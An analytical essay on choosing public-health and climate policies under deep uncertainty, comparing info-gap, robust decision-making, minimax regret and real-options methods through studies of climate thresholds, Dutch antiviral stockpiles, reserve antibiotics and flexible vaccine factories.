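Many health problems do have a usable estimate. Ben-Haim, Dacso and Zetola (2012), in *Info-gap management of public health Policy for TB with HIV-prevalence*, applied info-gap analysis to tuberculosis in places where HIV is common. They regard models of the disease as highly uncertain because the observations behind them come from other times and places. Those observations are still about tuberculosis, so it makes sense to ask how wrong the models could be before a treatment programme failed.

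A ministry preparing for an unknown pathogen has no similar estimate to start from. It can still rank two plans if one meets the requirement in every future where the other does, and in some others. That plan is at least as robust whatever estimate the analyst starts from and however the sets of possible futures widen around it. In the opening example, if the ministry requires losses of no more than $80 billion, generic preparedness meets the requirement under either hazard, while the specific bet meets it only under the named one. If the limit is $50 billion, the specific bet meets it under the named hazard and generic preparedness never does. The ministry can read both rankings off the table, so it needs neither a best estimate nor info-gap analysis to make them.

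When each plan succeeds only where the other fails, the best estimate determines which one the method favours. Suppose generic preparedness did nothing against the named hazard, and the loss was $100 billion. Each plan would then keep losses within a limit of $80 billion for only one hazard. An analyst who starts from the named hazard would find that only the bet has any robustness, while one who starts from a different hazard would find that only generic preparedness does. A ministry's best estimate will usually describe a hazard it already knows, so the method will tend to favour spending against that hazard.

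The lack of an upper limit on *h* also does not add hazards that nobody has listed to the analysis. Ben-Haim describes info-gap uncertainty as unbounded and includes discovery and surprise in it, but the sets in the lecture contain only different numbers of susceptible people in the same epidemic. However large *h* becomes, they leave out a crop disease, as do the simulated futures in RDM.

A ministry can avoid part of this problem by estimating the burden on its services instead of the hazard. The engineer does not need to know whether the load on a beam will be snow or people. Similarly, a hospital service can take its busiest week of the past decade as the estimate and work out how much larger a surge it could handle, whatever the cause. This would let the ministry compare ways of adding beds or staff, but it could not compare beds with a vaccine stockpile, because the vaccine's value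 depends on the pathogen.

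## Climate thresholds: several methods on one kind of problem

Most of the cases so far used only one method each, so it is hard to tell whether their recommendations differ because of the methods or because of the problems. *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) applies both info-gap analysis and RDM to the question of how quickly to cut greenhouse gas emissions when warming might trigger an abrupt change in the climate.

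### Two methods and one ocean current

The abrupt change was a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. Hall and colleagues used a version of DICE, a model of the economy and the climate, in which the circulation collapses at great economic cost once carbon dioxide passes a threshold. Nobody knows where that threshold lies, but the study allowed for people to learn about it over time. The comparison in the preprint covered four strategies and 2,662 futures, according to Sniedovich (2011), *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*.

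The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. Hall and colleagues found that the methods differ in the order of their analysis and in how they treat losses, gains and imprecise probabilities.

As a simplified example, suppose gradual cuts let carbon dioxide peak at 600 parts per million (ppm), while fast cuts hold it to 520 ppm and cost an extra 1% of world output. A collapse would cost 10% of output, and the threshold that triggers it could be anywhere from 450 to 850 ppm.

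| Position of the threshold | Share of the range | Gradual cuts | Fast cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450–520 ppm | 17.5% | loss 10, regret 0 | loss 11, regret 1 |
| 520–600 ppm | 20% | loss 10, regret 9 | loss 1, regret 0 |
| 600–850 ppm | 62.5% | loss 0, regret 0 | loss 1, regret 1 |

Suppose an info-gap analyst's best estimate of the threshold is 700 ppm, and the government will accept a loss of up to 2%. Gradual cuts stay within that limit if the estimate is off by up to 14%, and fast cuts if it is off by up to 26%, so fast cuts are more robust. If the best estimate were 500 ppm, both plans would exceed the 2% limit even if the estimate were correct, and the method could not rank them.

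An RDM analyst would start from the whole range of possible thresholds instead of an estimate, and find that fast cuts prevent a collapse only if the threshold lies between 520 and 600 ppm. The analyst could then ask climate scientists whether the probability of a threshold in that range is above 10%, since above that level fast cuts have the lower expected loss. Info-gap analysts can instead treat a probability as one more estimate that might be wrong, as Ben-Gad and colleagues did with the probability of an attack.

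The methods also treat good luck differently. If the threshold is above 600 ppm, gradual cuts save 1% of output, and a regret calculation counts that saving against fast cuts. Info-gap robustness does not count it, because fast cuts still meet the requirement. An info-gap analyst would consider it under a separate measure, opportuneness.

Sniedovich objected that four strategies and 2,662 futures give only 10,648 results, so a computer could check every future and there was no reason to search outwards from an estimate. This objection is right for a problem this small. Sniedovich also complained that the preprint did not specify how the model scored each strategy, so readers could not check the results.

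A third objection was that the preprint says neither method strictly ranks the options, although Ben-Haim tells analysts to choose the most robust one. Which option is most robust still depends on the requirement, as it did for the two interventions in Ben-Haim's lecture. In the table, a government that would accept a loss of only 0.5% would have to prefer gradual cuts, because fast cuts always cause a larger loss.

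### Searching near an estimate or across the whole range

*Comparison of robust optimization and info-gap methods for water resource management* (Roach, Kapelan and colleagues, 2016) tests the same distinction on a case resembling a water supply zone in Sussex, in southern England, where future demand and the effects of climate change were uncertain. It compares info-gap analysis with robust optimisation, in which an algorithm generates plans and tests them across a wide set of futures.

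Robust optimisation found cheaper plans than info-gap analysis at every target level of robustness. Roach and colleagues attribute the difference to the way info-gap analysis orders futures, which made its test more selective and stringent.

A single failure close to the estimate limits a plan's info-gap robustness, however well the plan does elsewhere, but it barely changes a count of the plan's successes. Whether info-gap's strictness is worthwhile depends on how much the planner trusts the estimate.

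The Sussex comparison cannot show how much of the extra cost came from this, because the info-gap analysis compared only plans that people had specified in advance, while the algorithm could generate its own. A wider choice of plans would tend to lower costs under any definition of robustness.

### Minimax regret over models and discount rates

DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, applied minimax regret to two disputes at once, over which of six climate models is right and over how to discount across generations. Warming per trillion tonnes of carbon emitted ranges from 1.57°C to 2.44°C across the models.

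The other dispute was over the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one. At 1% a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $37 today, and at 7% as about 12 cents. Economists disagree about the rate partly because they cannot predict growth and partly because they have different views on what people owe later generations.

DeCanio and colleagues combined the six models with seven discount rates, from 1% to 7%, to get 42 possible worlds. They calculated the best path of emissions cuts for each world, added a policy of no cuts, and worked out the regret of all 43 policies in every world. The minimax-regret choice was a path based on a 2% discount rate under all nine combinations of cost and damage assumptions that they tried. Peak warming stayed below 2°C in seven of the nine.

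Under the paper's middle assumptions, the selected path has a maximum regret of 0.27% of the discounted value of future world output. Its regret is about equally close to that maximum in two opposite cases. The path cuts emissions too little if the right discount rate is 1% and the climate is highly sensitive, and too much if the rate is 4% and the climate is the least sensitive of the six.

DeCanio and colleagues present the result as a new reason to use a low discount rate of about 2%, but the recommendation depends heavily on where their list of rates begins. Removing the 1% rate and recalculating from their published regrets moves the selected rate to 3%, and removing 2% as well moves it to 4%. The rule selects the second-lowest rate each time.

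Treating values as futures is also open to question, because later observations can show that a climate model was wrong but not that someone cared too much about their great-grandchildren. DeCanio and colleagues defend the approach as a way to build consensus, since it limits how bad the chosen policy can look to anyone in the dispute. That is a reasonable aim for a negotiation, but the approach gives whoever holds the most extreme view in the analysis a large influence on the result.

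### One set of regrets, three answers

The next table applies three definitions of robustness to the published regrets for the same 42 worlds, so only the definition changes. The second, the smallest mean regret, gives the same choice as minimising expected cost when all 42 worlds are assumed equally likely. The third is the 75th-percentile rule from the California study.

| Definition of the best policy | Discount rate behind the selected path | Largest regret | Mean regret | 75th-percentile regret |
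|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest largest regret | 2% | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Smallest mean regret | 3% | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Smallest 75th-percentile regret | 4% | 2.06 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

Regrets are percentages of discounted future output. The path based on 4% looks best by the third definition because its serious regrets fall mostly in worlds with a 1% discount rate, which make up only a seventh of the list. McPhail, Maier and colleagues note in *Robustness Metrics* that several studies have found that different measures of robustness rank the same options differently.

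All three definitions rule out doing nothing. Without emissions cuts, the largest regret is 44% of discounted output and the 75th-percentile regret is about 3.8%, both far above the figures for any of the selected paths. In this model, the evidence supports cutting emissions whichever definition is used, but the choice among the three paths depends on the definition.

Research from the EDHEC Climate Institute found a similar division. When only economic growth or the cost of cutting emissions was uncertain, gradual cuts were better than steep ones under minimax, maximin and even maximax, which is based only on the best outcomes. With slight uncertainty about how sharply damage rises with temperature, steep cuts became better under some criteria. A small change was enough because the standard DICE assumption about damage was very close to the point at which steep cuts become the better choice.

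### One hundred models

The most recent of these studies, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, July 2026), covers many more models than the others. The researchers built 100 models by combining five projections of population and economic growth, two climate models, two cost functions and five damage functions. They calculated the best emissions path for each model and tested every path in all 100.

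The minimax regret path reached net zero in 2050, as did the path with the smallest mean regret. Peak warming under the minimax regret path averaged 2.2°C and never exceeded 2.6°C, while across all the paths and models it reached as much as 5°C. When Rennels and colleagues instead gave every model equal probability and maximised expected welfare, the resulting path reached net zero nearly 30 years later.

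Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon caused four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regrets were 15 times as great. The worst cases came from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth.

Rennels and colleagues conclude that aversion to regret calls for faster emissions cuts than maximising expected outcomes does, but their result for mean regret does not support this. By their formulas, the path with the smallest mean regret is also the one with the highest average welfare among the 100 candidates. The path that reaches net zero 30 years later maximises the same average, but over all feasible paths. A difference in attitude to regret therefore cannot explain the gap. The restriction to 100 candidates might explain it, since each was the best path for a single model and none was designed as a compromise between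 models. The date of net zero may also exaggerate the difference, because the two paths diverge mainly after 2050.

The choice of models also matters. The five damage functions differ widely, but both cost functions come from one version of DICE and differ only in when removing carbon from the air becomes feasible. AlphaGalileo's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* reports a study in which aversion to uncertainty about damage increased emissions cuts, while aversion to uncertainty about the cost of cuts reduced them. Using five varied damage functions and only two similar cost functions may therefore favour fast cuts. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of cost functions.

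They also largely left out climate tipping points, which would probably have the opposite effect. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, describes a model with five interacting tipping risks, including the Atlantic circulation and the Greenland ice sheet. Adding them raised the social cost of carbon (the damage from one more unit of emissions) nearly eightfold. Choosing which mechanisms to model can therefore matter as much as choosing a definition of robustness.

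### Hazards with a sudden onset

Thresholds make the definition of robustness especially important. In the simplified problem, minimax regret selects fast cuts, because their largest regret is 1% of output, compared with 9% for gradual cuts. Maximin selects gradual cuts, because a very low threshold leads to collapse under either policy, and fast cuts cost more. With thresholds sampled evenly across the range, the 75th-percentile rule also selects gradual cuts, because they have no regret in 80% of the futures. It would still select them if a collapse cost half of world output.

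If harm increased steadily with emissions, a plan that was slightly too weak would do slightly worse than an adequate one in most futures, and a percentile would show the difference. With a threshold, the two plans differ greatly in a narrow band of futures and hardly at all elsewhere.

Health services have thresholds of this kind. Suppose a country's hospitals can treat 5,000 seriously ill patients at once, and the ministry could pay to raise that to 6,000. The extra beds prevent a breakdown only if a surge peaks between those two numbers. The ministry can learn something from evidence about how often surges reach that size and how many people die when hospitals are overwhelmed. How much weight to give a rare breakdown is a separate decision, and ministers should make it openly instead of leaving it to an analyst's choice of percentile.

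The onset of a hazard also changes what spending is worth. In the models Cai reviews, the social cost of carbon drops as soon as a tipping event happens, because cutting emissions can no longer prevent it. The exception is when the event makes other tipping events more likely. Similarly, laboratory security loses its value against a pathogen once that pathogen has escaped, while protective equipment becomes valuable. A ministry that expects little warning has to buy both in advance.

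These calculations included only thresholds that the researchers had thought of. Hall and colleagues did not know the threshold at which the Atlantic circulation would collapse, but they knew to include one. Emissions cuts reduce the risk of crossing any threshold that warming could trigger, including ones nobody has identified, and the calculations leave out this advantage. Few health measures act on so many hazards through one cause. Cleaner indoor air comes close for airborne infections, but it would do nothing about contaminated food.

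## Real options: the Dutch stockpile of influenza antivirals

How much warning a ministry expects also affects when it should buy. If news about a hazard is likely to arrive before the hazard does, the ministry may gain by waiting for that news before spending its money. Real-options valuation estimates this gain. Attema, Lugnér and Feenstra (2010), in *Investment in antiviral drugs*, used it to value a stockpile of drugs against an influenza pandemic. Such a stockpile prepares for a specific hazard, because the drugs do little against anything other than influenza viruses.

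*Lessons from the pandemic on the value of research infrastructure* traces the idea partly to the economist Burton Weisbrod, who argued that people can value access to a public service, such as spare ambulances, even if they may never use it. The idea also came from business investment, where a firm considers spending money it cannot get back on a project whose value is uncertain. Weisbrod's argument favours spending now to have a choice later, while the business version, which Attema and colleagues used, often favours waiting.

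### The value of waiting

Suppose a stock of antivirals costs €100 million and would prevent €1 billion of losses in a pandemic. The chance of a pandemic in the coming year is 1%. By the end of the year, scientists will know whether a bird flu virus is adapting to humans. The chance of a pandemic over the following years is 20% if it is and 4% if it isn't. The two findings are equally likely.

Buying now is worth about €29 million on average, which would justify it in an ordinary calculation. But waiting is worth about €50 million on average, even allowing for the chance that the pandemic arrives first, because a ministry that waits will buy only if the news is bad and will otherwise save its money. The ministry should therefore wait, unless the chance of a pandemic in that first year is above about 3%.

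The difference of €21 million comes entirely from the news about bird flu that the ministry would receive while it waits. If nobody were monitoring the disease, the ministry would learn nothing by waiting and should buy at once. Disease surveillance, a generic measure, thus makes it more worthwhile to delay a specific one, such as buying antivirals. The result also depends on the purchase being hard to reverse. If the ministry could sell unwanted drugs at full price, it would have no reason to wait.

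### The stockpile as a now-or-never purchase

An ordinary cost-effectiveness study ignores the possibility of waiting. Lugnér and Postma (2009) carried out such a study for the Netherlands in *Investment decisions in influenza pandemic contingency planning*. The country already held five million doses of oseltamivir (Tamiflu), two-thirds as powder that keeps for ten years and the rest as tablets that keep for five. Maintaining the stock for 30 years, with renewals, would cost about €177 million.

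To estimate the benefit, Lugnér and Postma used an epidemic model with contagiousness based on the Asian flu of 1957. In the model, 38% of the population would fall ill without treatment. They assumed that treatment within 48 hours would halve deaths and the use of health care for complications. They then multiplied the benefit in a pandemic by the risk of one within 30 years. They valued a life-year at €20,000, a figure often suggested in the Netherlands but not an official limit.

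On that basis, the stock is worth its cost if the risk is above 29%. This implies a benefit of about €610 million in a pandemic, since 29% of that equals the cost of €177 million. Counting the work that sick people would miss lowers the break-even risk to 11%.

Lugnér and Postma compared these figures with a risk of 37%, which is the chance of exactly one pandemic in 30 years. They assumed a rate of 3% a year because the twentieth century had three influenza pandemics. But the drugs would also be useful if there were two or three pandemics in that period, and the chance of at least one is 59%, which they reported but did not use in the comparison. They warned that, counting only health-care costs, the stock would not be cost-effective if half the population fell ill, or if only 60% of patients took the drugs instead of 80%. In both cases the break-even risk was at least 37% but may have been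 below 59%, in which case the stock would be cost-effective.

### The critical hazard rate

Attema and colleagues replace the fixed risk with a hazard rate, the chance per year that a pandemic begins, and let it vary over time. They model its uncertain changes as Brownian motion, the random movement that finance theorists use to model share prices. At each moment the ministry can buy the stock or wait. A Bellman equation compares the value of buying now with the expected value of still having the choice a moment later. Solving it gives a critical hazard rate, and the ministry buys only once the hazard rate reaches it.

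A textbook version of the calculation shows what determines the critical rate. De Mello-Sampayo (2024), in *Strategic flexibility in healthcare*, sets it out for a health technology whose benefits vary at random, and the same algebra works for a stockpile if the hazard rate is what varies. Let *I* be the cost of buying and maintaining the stock, *B* its benefit in each pandemic, *ρ* the discount rate and *σ* the volatility, meaning roughly how far the hazard rate moves in a typical year as a fraction of itself. If the hazard rate has no upward or downward trend, the critical rate is

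*λ*\* = [*β*/(*β* − 1)] × *ρI*/*B*, where *β* = ½ + √(¼ + 2*ρ*/*σ*²)

The last part, *ρI*/*B*, is the hazard rate at which a now-or-never purchase breaks even. The fraction in front is always above 1, so a ministry that can wait should buy only at a higher hazard rate. In de Mello-Sampayo's example, where the discount rate and volatility are both 5%, benefits must exceed costs by 17% to justify buying.

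A pandemic risk of 29% over 30 years corresponds to about 1.1% a year. The next table shows that figure multiplied by the fraction for several volatilities, with the discount rate kept at 5%. The results are rough because the formula assumes the stock lasts indefinitely.

| Volatility of the hazard rate | Multiplier | Annual chance of a pandemic at which to buy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.1% |
| 5% | 1.17 | 1.3% |
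| 20% | 1.86 | 2.1% |
| 50% | 4.27 | 4.9% |

At the historical rate of 3% a year, the ministry should buy in the first three cases and wait in the last. The best choice changes from buying to waiting at a volatility of about 32%. That figure is plausible. Lugnér and Postma noted that counting the 2009 swine flu outbreak would raise the estimated rate from 3% to about 4%, an increase of a third from a single event. But three or four pandemics in a century are far too few to establish whether the volatility is 20% or 50%.

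Two practical points favour buying sooner than the formula suggests. First, the purchase is easier to reverse than building a dam, because drugs expire and a ministry that changes its mind can decline to renew the stock after five or ten years. Second, the formula assumes that the ministry can always buy later at the same price, but an alarming virus would lead many governments to order the same drug at once.

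### Why risk aversion favours buying sooner

Attema and colleagues found that risk aversion is a reason to invest sooner when the investment is a precaution. The ministry faces risk whether or not it invests, and the stockpile reduces that risk. In earlier applications of real options, risk aversion was another reason to delay. A firm that builds a factory exchanges money it is sure of for uncertain profits, and a cautious firm wants better odds before doing so.

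Suppose a country has wealth of 100, a pandemic would cost it 40, and a stockpile costing 1 would reduce that loss to 30. A planner who cares only about the average outcome would buy the stockpile if the chance of a pandemic were above 10%. For a risk-averse planner who values wealth by its logarithm, so that each unit matters more to a poorer country, the break-even chance falls to 6.7%, because the stockpile helps when the country is poorest. The same risk aversion would make a business venture that cost 1 and might return 10 less attractive, raising its break-even chance of success from 10% to 10.4%.

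The effect can be important because a stockpile may never be used. *Evidence synthesis and decision modelling to support complex decisions*, a British study of antivirals published in 2017, estimated an average net benefit of £444 million, but if no pandemic came before the drugs expired, the country would lose what it had paid for them. A minister who worries about being blamed for expired drugs might reject such a purchase. For the country, the purchase resembles fire insurance, which also loses money in most years.

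Attema and colleagues also adapted the model to departures from expected utility, including prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose. In that theory, people give too much weight to small probabilities, which could also lead a ministry to buy early. This is a worse reason to buy early than risk aversion, because it rests on misjudging the odds.

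### An antibiotic held in reserve

A drug can also lose its value through use. Bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic when doctors prescribe it widely, and resistance is slow and costly to reverse. *Investing in antibiotics to alleviate future catastrophic outcomes* (2019) calculates whether Britain should keep a new oral antibiotic in reserve for an influenza pandemic, when many patients would catch bacterial infections as well. Holding the drug back preserves the option of using it in a pandemic, but patients go without its benefits in the meantime.

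The study compares releasing the antibiotic at once with withholding it until a pandemic begins. The cost of developing the drug makes no difference to this comparison, because the country pays it either way. Let *b* be the yearly benefit of the drug before a pandemic and *P* its benefit during one, also expressed per year. Let *h* be the yearly chance of a pandemic, *r* the rate at which the drug loses effectiveness in wide use, *ρ* the discount rate and *k* one divided by the length of the pandemic in years. Leaving out any benefits after the pandemic, withholding the drug is better if

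*b*/*P* < *rh*/[(*ρ* + *h*)(*ρ* + *r* + *k*)]

If resistance never develops, *r* is zero and the condition fails, so the drug should be used immediately. In the study's main case, a pandemic occurs once in 150 years on average and lasts 15 weeks, the drug loses 2% of its effectiveness a year, and the discount rate is 3.5%. To meet the condition, the benefit per year during the pandemic must be about 1,000 times the benefit per year before it. The drug must therefore do as much good in those 15 weeks as in roughly 300 ordinary years.

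It may well do so. In the main case, about 455,000 people catch a strain of *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists every other oral antibiotic. Hospitals could treat some of them with drugs given into a vein, and the value of withholding the new antibiotic depends heavily on how many:

| Share of these patients whom hospitals can treat | Deaths from the resistant strain without the new drug | Value of withholding it |
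|---|---|---|
| 20% | 109,500 | $2.2 billion |
| 50% | 68,000 | $578 million |
| 80% | 27,000 | −$1.1 billion |

Hospital capacity is a generic measure. More of it makes holding the drug back less worthwhile, which is the opposite of the effect surveillance had in the earlier example.

The result also depends on how often pandemics occur. If hospitals can treat half the patients and a pandemic comes once in 100 years, withholding the drug is worthwhile when the resistant strain causes more than about 4.5% of the bacterial infections. The threshold rises to 18% if a pandemic comes once in 500 years. The study assumes that the strain causes 10% of the infections.

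An effective antibiotic in reserve would also be useful in an outbreak of food poisoning, or if resistant bacteria forced intensive care units to close. The study mentions both uses but values the drug only for a single influenza pandemic, so it probably understates the case for restraint. Including the other uses would require a hazard rate for each, which nobody can estimate for a bacterium that has not yet been described.

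### Where the probabilities come from

The main difficulty with real options as a method for deep uncertainty is that nobody can measure the hazard rate of a pandemic that has not started. A trader valuing an option on a share can see the share's price and estimate its volatility from years of daily records. A farmer can at least measure the disease in a field. *Economically optimal timing for crop disease control under uncertainty* finds that at any point in the season there is a level of infection above which the farmer should treat the crop, and below which it is better to wait and learn more.

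Even when an option is valued using a market price, the probability of a pandemic has to come from another source. In a master's thesis on how Italy might buy antivirals, Testi valued an option on the price of Paxlovid, a Covid-19 drug, and then multiplied the result by an assumed probability of a pandemic.

Real options theory can account for sudden events. De Mello-Sampayo explains that analysts can model the emergence of a new technology as a Poisson process, which has a fixed chance of producing a jump in each period. But the analyst has to supply that chance, and planners do not know it for technologies that AI-accelerated science may create.

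The Dutch parliament debated this problem during the Covid-19 pandemic. Veldman (2020), a member of parliament, proposed in *Initiatiefnota van het lid Veldman over anticiperen op toekomstscenario's* that decisions about vaccines and antibiotics use real option values. Veldman argued that the choice is between "now" and "not now", whereas cost-effectiveness studies allow only yes or no. For example, the Netherlands had declined to offer a meningococcus B vaccine partly because it was very poor value, but an outbreak could quickly make it very good value.

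The minister for medical care, Tamara van Ark, replied in February 2021 that too many of the necessary figures were too uncertain to produce a meaningful value (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de minister voor Medische Zorg*, 2021). They included the nature of the pathogen, the number of countries that would buy a vaccine and which candidate would get through its trials. Van Ark agreed to study whether parts of the approach could be useful. A week later, *Motie van het lid Wörsdörfer* (Wörsdörfer, 2021) asked the government to investigate how vaccine assessments could explicitly take future risks into account.

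### Solving for the threshold

One reply is to calculate the break-even probability, as in the opening example, and ask only whether the true probability is higher. *Cost-Benefit of Stockpiling Drugs for Influenza Pandemic* (2005) found that stockpiling oseltamivir would save the economy money if pandemics came more often than once in 80 years. It counted at least 31 influenza pandemics in the past 400 years, while the antibiotic study counted about three a century. These rates differ by more than a factor of two, but both are well above the threshold, so the ministry does not need to decide which is right.

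This works less well when the decision maker can wait, because the threshold then depends on the volatility. In the table for the Dutch stockpile, the threshold ranges from 1.1% to 4.9% a year, which includes the historical rate of 3%.

The threshold is useful for an unlisted hazard only if the measure would work against that hazard. Buying oseltamivir to prepare for a new bacterial disease would make no sense, however probable the disease was. A stock of masks would help in most epidemics that spread through the air, so the ministry needs only the combined rate of all such epidemics, including those caused by unknown pathogens. History offers some evidence about this rate, since past pandemics include several that nobody foresaw, but it is a poor guide if new technology is changing the rate.

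Waiting is also less valuable when the hazard is unlisted. Postponing a purchase is worthwhile only if useful news arrives before the outbreak, and the first news of an unlisted hazard may be the outbreak itself. A ministry that expects no warning should therefore use the ordinary break-even rate when deciding whether to buy masks, even if it is right to wait before buying a drug against a virus it already monitors.

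### Looking for flexibility without pricing it

Veldman took the idea of real options from Dutch water policy, where engineers have to build locks and flood defences without knowing how far the sea will rise. Veldman cited Bos and Zwaneveld (2014), who concluded in *Reële opties en de waarde van flexibiliteit bij natte infrastructuur* that identifying the possibilities for flexibility usually matters more than estimating their value. If one flexible design is better in all circumstances, there is no need to estimate its value. Bos and Zwaneveld call this a "no regret" solution. Their definition is stricter than the usual one in policy papers, and close to what decision theorists call dominance.

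When a valuation is necessary, they recommend simple, rough estimates under several sets of assumptions. Refining the estimates often adds little accuracy and makes the analysis harder to explain to decision-makers. *Reële opties en het waarderen van flexibiliteit bij infrastructuurprojecten*, a follow-up by van der Pol, Bos and Zwaneveld (2016), applied decision trees (diagrams of successive choices and chance events) to the conversion of a lock, the replacement of a bridge and an imaginary motorway widening.

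A health ministry that followed this advice would try to avoid an all-or-nothing purchase. It could buy a small stock now and arrange the right to buy more, or pay to keep adaptable production capacity available. In 2019 the Dutch government told parliament that it had such contracts with two manufacturers, which would supply 7.5 million influenza vaccines in a pandemic. Drug manufacturers have also offered hospitals the right to buy antivirals in a severe outbreak in return for an annual fee. Harrington and Hsu (2009) showed that these programmes raise the manufacturers' profits but could increase or decrease the amount of drugs in store before a pandemic. A hospital that would otherwise have bought a stock may settle for the right to buy one, and may then not get the drugs if the manufacturer cannot supply everyone who holds that right.

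The advice of Bos and Zwaneveld is sound but incomplete, because flexibility costs money and a fixed budget cannot cover every kind. If no design is best in all circumstances, the ministry needs some way to choose, and rough estimates made under different assumptions can favour different designs.

### Combining options with a regret rule

Decision makers can use a regret rule to make that choice. *A real options methodology for multi-stage project selection* (Belz, Eckhause and colleagues, 2025) combines a regret rule with real options for a NASA programme that funds small technology firms. NASA first gives many firms a grant of up to about $125,000 each for six months of work. This buys NASA the option to choose some of them for a second grant of up to $750,000 once it knows the early results.

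People disagreed about what the programme should value, such as a technology's final maturity, the progress it made or the size of the firm. Belz and colleagues set out 48 combinations of these values and looked for the funding plan with the smallest maximum regret, measured as a share of the best achievable result. That plan came within 19.3% of the best result under every combination. When they let the programme move money between the two stages, the maximum regret fell to 15%.

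The regret rule applied only to the disagreement about values. The probabilities that a project would advance came from NASA's 2009 to 2015 records of 1,926 first-stage grants, and no ministry has comparable records of engineered pathogens.

A planner can instead apply minimax regret to the probabilities. Treated as a now-or-never purchase, the Dutch stockpile costs €177 million and brings a benefit of €610 million if there is a pandemic. If the ministry can say only that the risk of a pandemic over 30 years is between 10% and 60%, its largest regret is €116 million if it buys and €189 million if it does not, so minimax regret favours buying. When there are two choices and the range includes the break-even risk, the rule always gives the same answer as comparing the midpoint of the range with the break-even risk, which here are 35% and 29%.

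The result depends on the ends of the range, as it did with the limits on the residual state. If the ministry lowers the top from 60% to 45%, the midpoint falls to 27.5% and the rule rejects the stockpile. If the ministry claims to know nothing and uses the full range from 0% to 100%, the rule treats the pandemic as 50% likely.

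## Real options: vaccine factories that can switch products

A stock of influenza drugs commits a ministry to one kind of virus before anyone knows which virus will come. A vaccine factory that can change products lets the ministry decide what to make after scientists have identified the pathogen. Economists have estimated the returns on such factories, and their estimates can be used to test generic preparedness without relying on the invented figures in the opening example.

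### What makes a factory flexible

A flexible factory uses a platform, a technology that can make vaccines against many diseases with the same process, raw materials, staff, buildings and quality checks (Newall, Beutels and colleagues, 2023, *Placing a value on increased flexible vaccine manufacturing capacity for future pandemics*). The leading example is messenger RNA (mRNA), which gives the body's cells instructions for making a piece of the virus. To change the vaccine, the manufacturer changes the instructions and keeps almost everything else. According to *mRNA and Next-Generation Vaccine Platforms for Pandemic Influenza Preparedness*, developing an mRNA influenza vaccine takes weeks, compared with months for the usual kind, which manufacturers grow in eggs.

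A ministry needs vaccine capacity that is both flexible and spare. An mRNA factory already running at full capacity on seasonal flu vaccine is flexible, but it can make a pandemic vaccine only by giving up the flu vaccine. An idle egg-based factory has spare capacity but cannot make mRNA vaccines. Newall and colleagues suggest building some factories larger than routine demand requires, or keeping buffer stocks of routine vaccines so that production of those vaccines can pause.

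mRNA suits this purpose because it is cheap to keep in reserve, though expensive to run. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2022), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, assume that mRNA capacity costs $1.50 to install for each course it can make in a year, and that each course then costs $6 to produce. For other vaccines, both figures are $3. Leaving out upkeep, mRNA is therefore cheaper if the pandemic lines will make less than half a year's output before they wear out.

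### The option to switch

The Dutch ministry already had the option to wait before buying antivirals, and buying them used up that option. Building a flexible factory creates an option, because the owner can switch to a pandemic vaccine if a pandemic comes and keep making routine vaccines if it doesn't. Not knowing which pathogen will arrive is therefore a reason to build the factory, whereas it was a reason to delay buying the drugs.

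Suppose a factory prevents €1 billion of losses in a pandemic if it can make the right vaccine. One design can make vaccines against only one family of viruses. Another costs the same and can switch between families, but its platform has only a 65% chance of producing a vaccine that works. The flexible design prevents €650 million of losses on average in a pandemic. Even if the dedicated design's vaccine never fails, it does better only if the ministry is more than 65% sure which family the virus will come from.

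In *Building Bridges*, Schöttler, Van der Pol and colleagues proposed using the Dutch real-options method for locks and flood defences to plan vaccine production. They left the quantitative analysis for future research.

### Why health services do not pay for flexibility

Many health services use health technology assessment, which usually compares a product's benefits with its cost, to decide which vaccines to buy. *Introducing an Expanded Value Framework in Health Technology Assessment of Vaccines* explains that assessors first designed their models for drugs that treat patients, so the models concentrate on direct health outcomes and health-care costs. If two flu vaccines protect people equally well, an assessor will prefer the cheaper one, even if the other comes from a factory that could switch products in a pandemic, so the manufacturer earns nothing extra for being able to switch.

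McElwee and Newall, in *The Value of Flexible Vaccine Manufacturing Capacity*, argue that assessors should count this ability as a separate benefit, and discuss three ways to estimate it:

- Preference studies ask people what they would pay for the extra protection, or infer it from what they already pay.
- Macroeconomic models estimate how much output a country would save if a vaccine arrived sooner.
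- Benefit-cost analysis adds up all the gains and costs to society.

They conclude that the value is uncertain but probably too large to ignore. Each approach needs information that is scarce under deep uncertainty. Survey respondents have to imagine the hazard, a macroeconomic model needs a particular pandemic to simulate, and a benefit-cost analysis needs the probability of one. Existing contracts avoid some of this difficulty. In 2022 Germany contracted five manufacturers to keep production lines ready for several types of vaccine, so the government must think this readiness is worth at least the price it accepted.

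Newall and colleagues warn that if a government pays more for flexible vaccines, assessors could count the same benefit twice, and the government would need contracts guaranteeing its access to the factory in an emergency.

### What pandemics cost on average

The fullest benefit-cost analysis is the capacity model of Glennerster, Snyder and Tan. Glennerster, Snyder, Che and two other economists later built on it in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, a 2024 working paper that became a chapter in a World Bank book.

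In the model, the world's expected losses from pandemics are $712 billion a year. Deaths account for $519 billion of this, lost output for $112 billion and lost schooling for $81 billion. The expected loss in the first year is about $430 billion by the paper's formula. The $712 billion figure is higher because the paper converts losses that grow with incomes into a constant yearly sum.

Glennerster and colleagues estimated the probabilities from a record of 476 epidemics since 1600, compiled by Marco Marani and colleagues. They assumed that the ratio of large epidemics to small ones has not changed in four centuries. They took the overall frequency from the latest 20 years of the record, seven of which had a detectable epidemic. On these assumptions, a pandemic at least as severe as Covid-19 comes once in 105 years.

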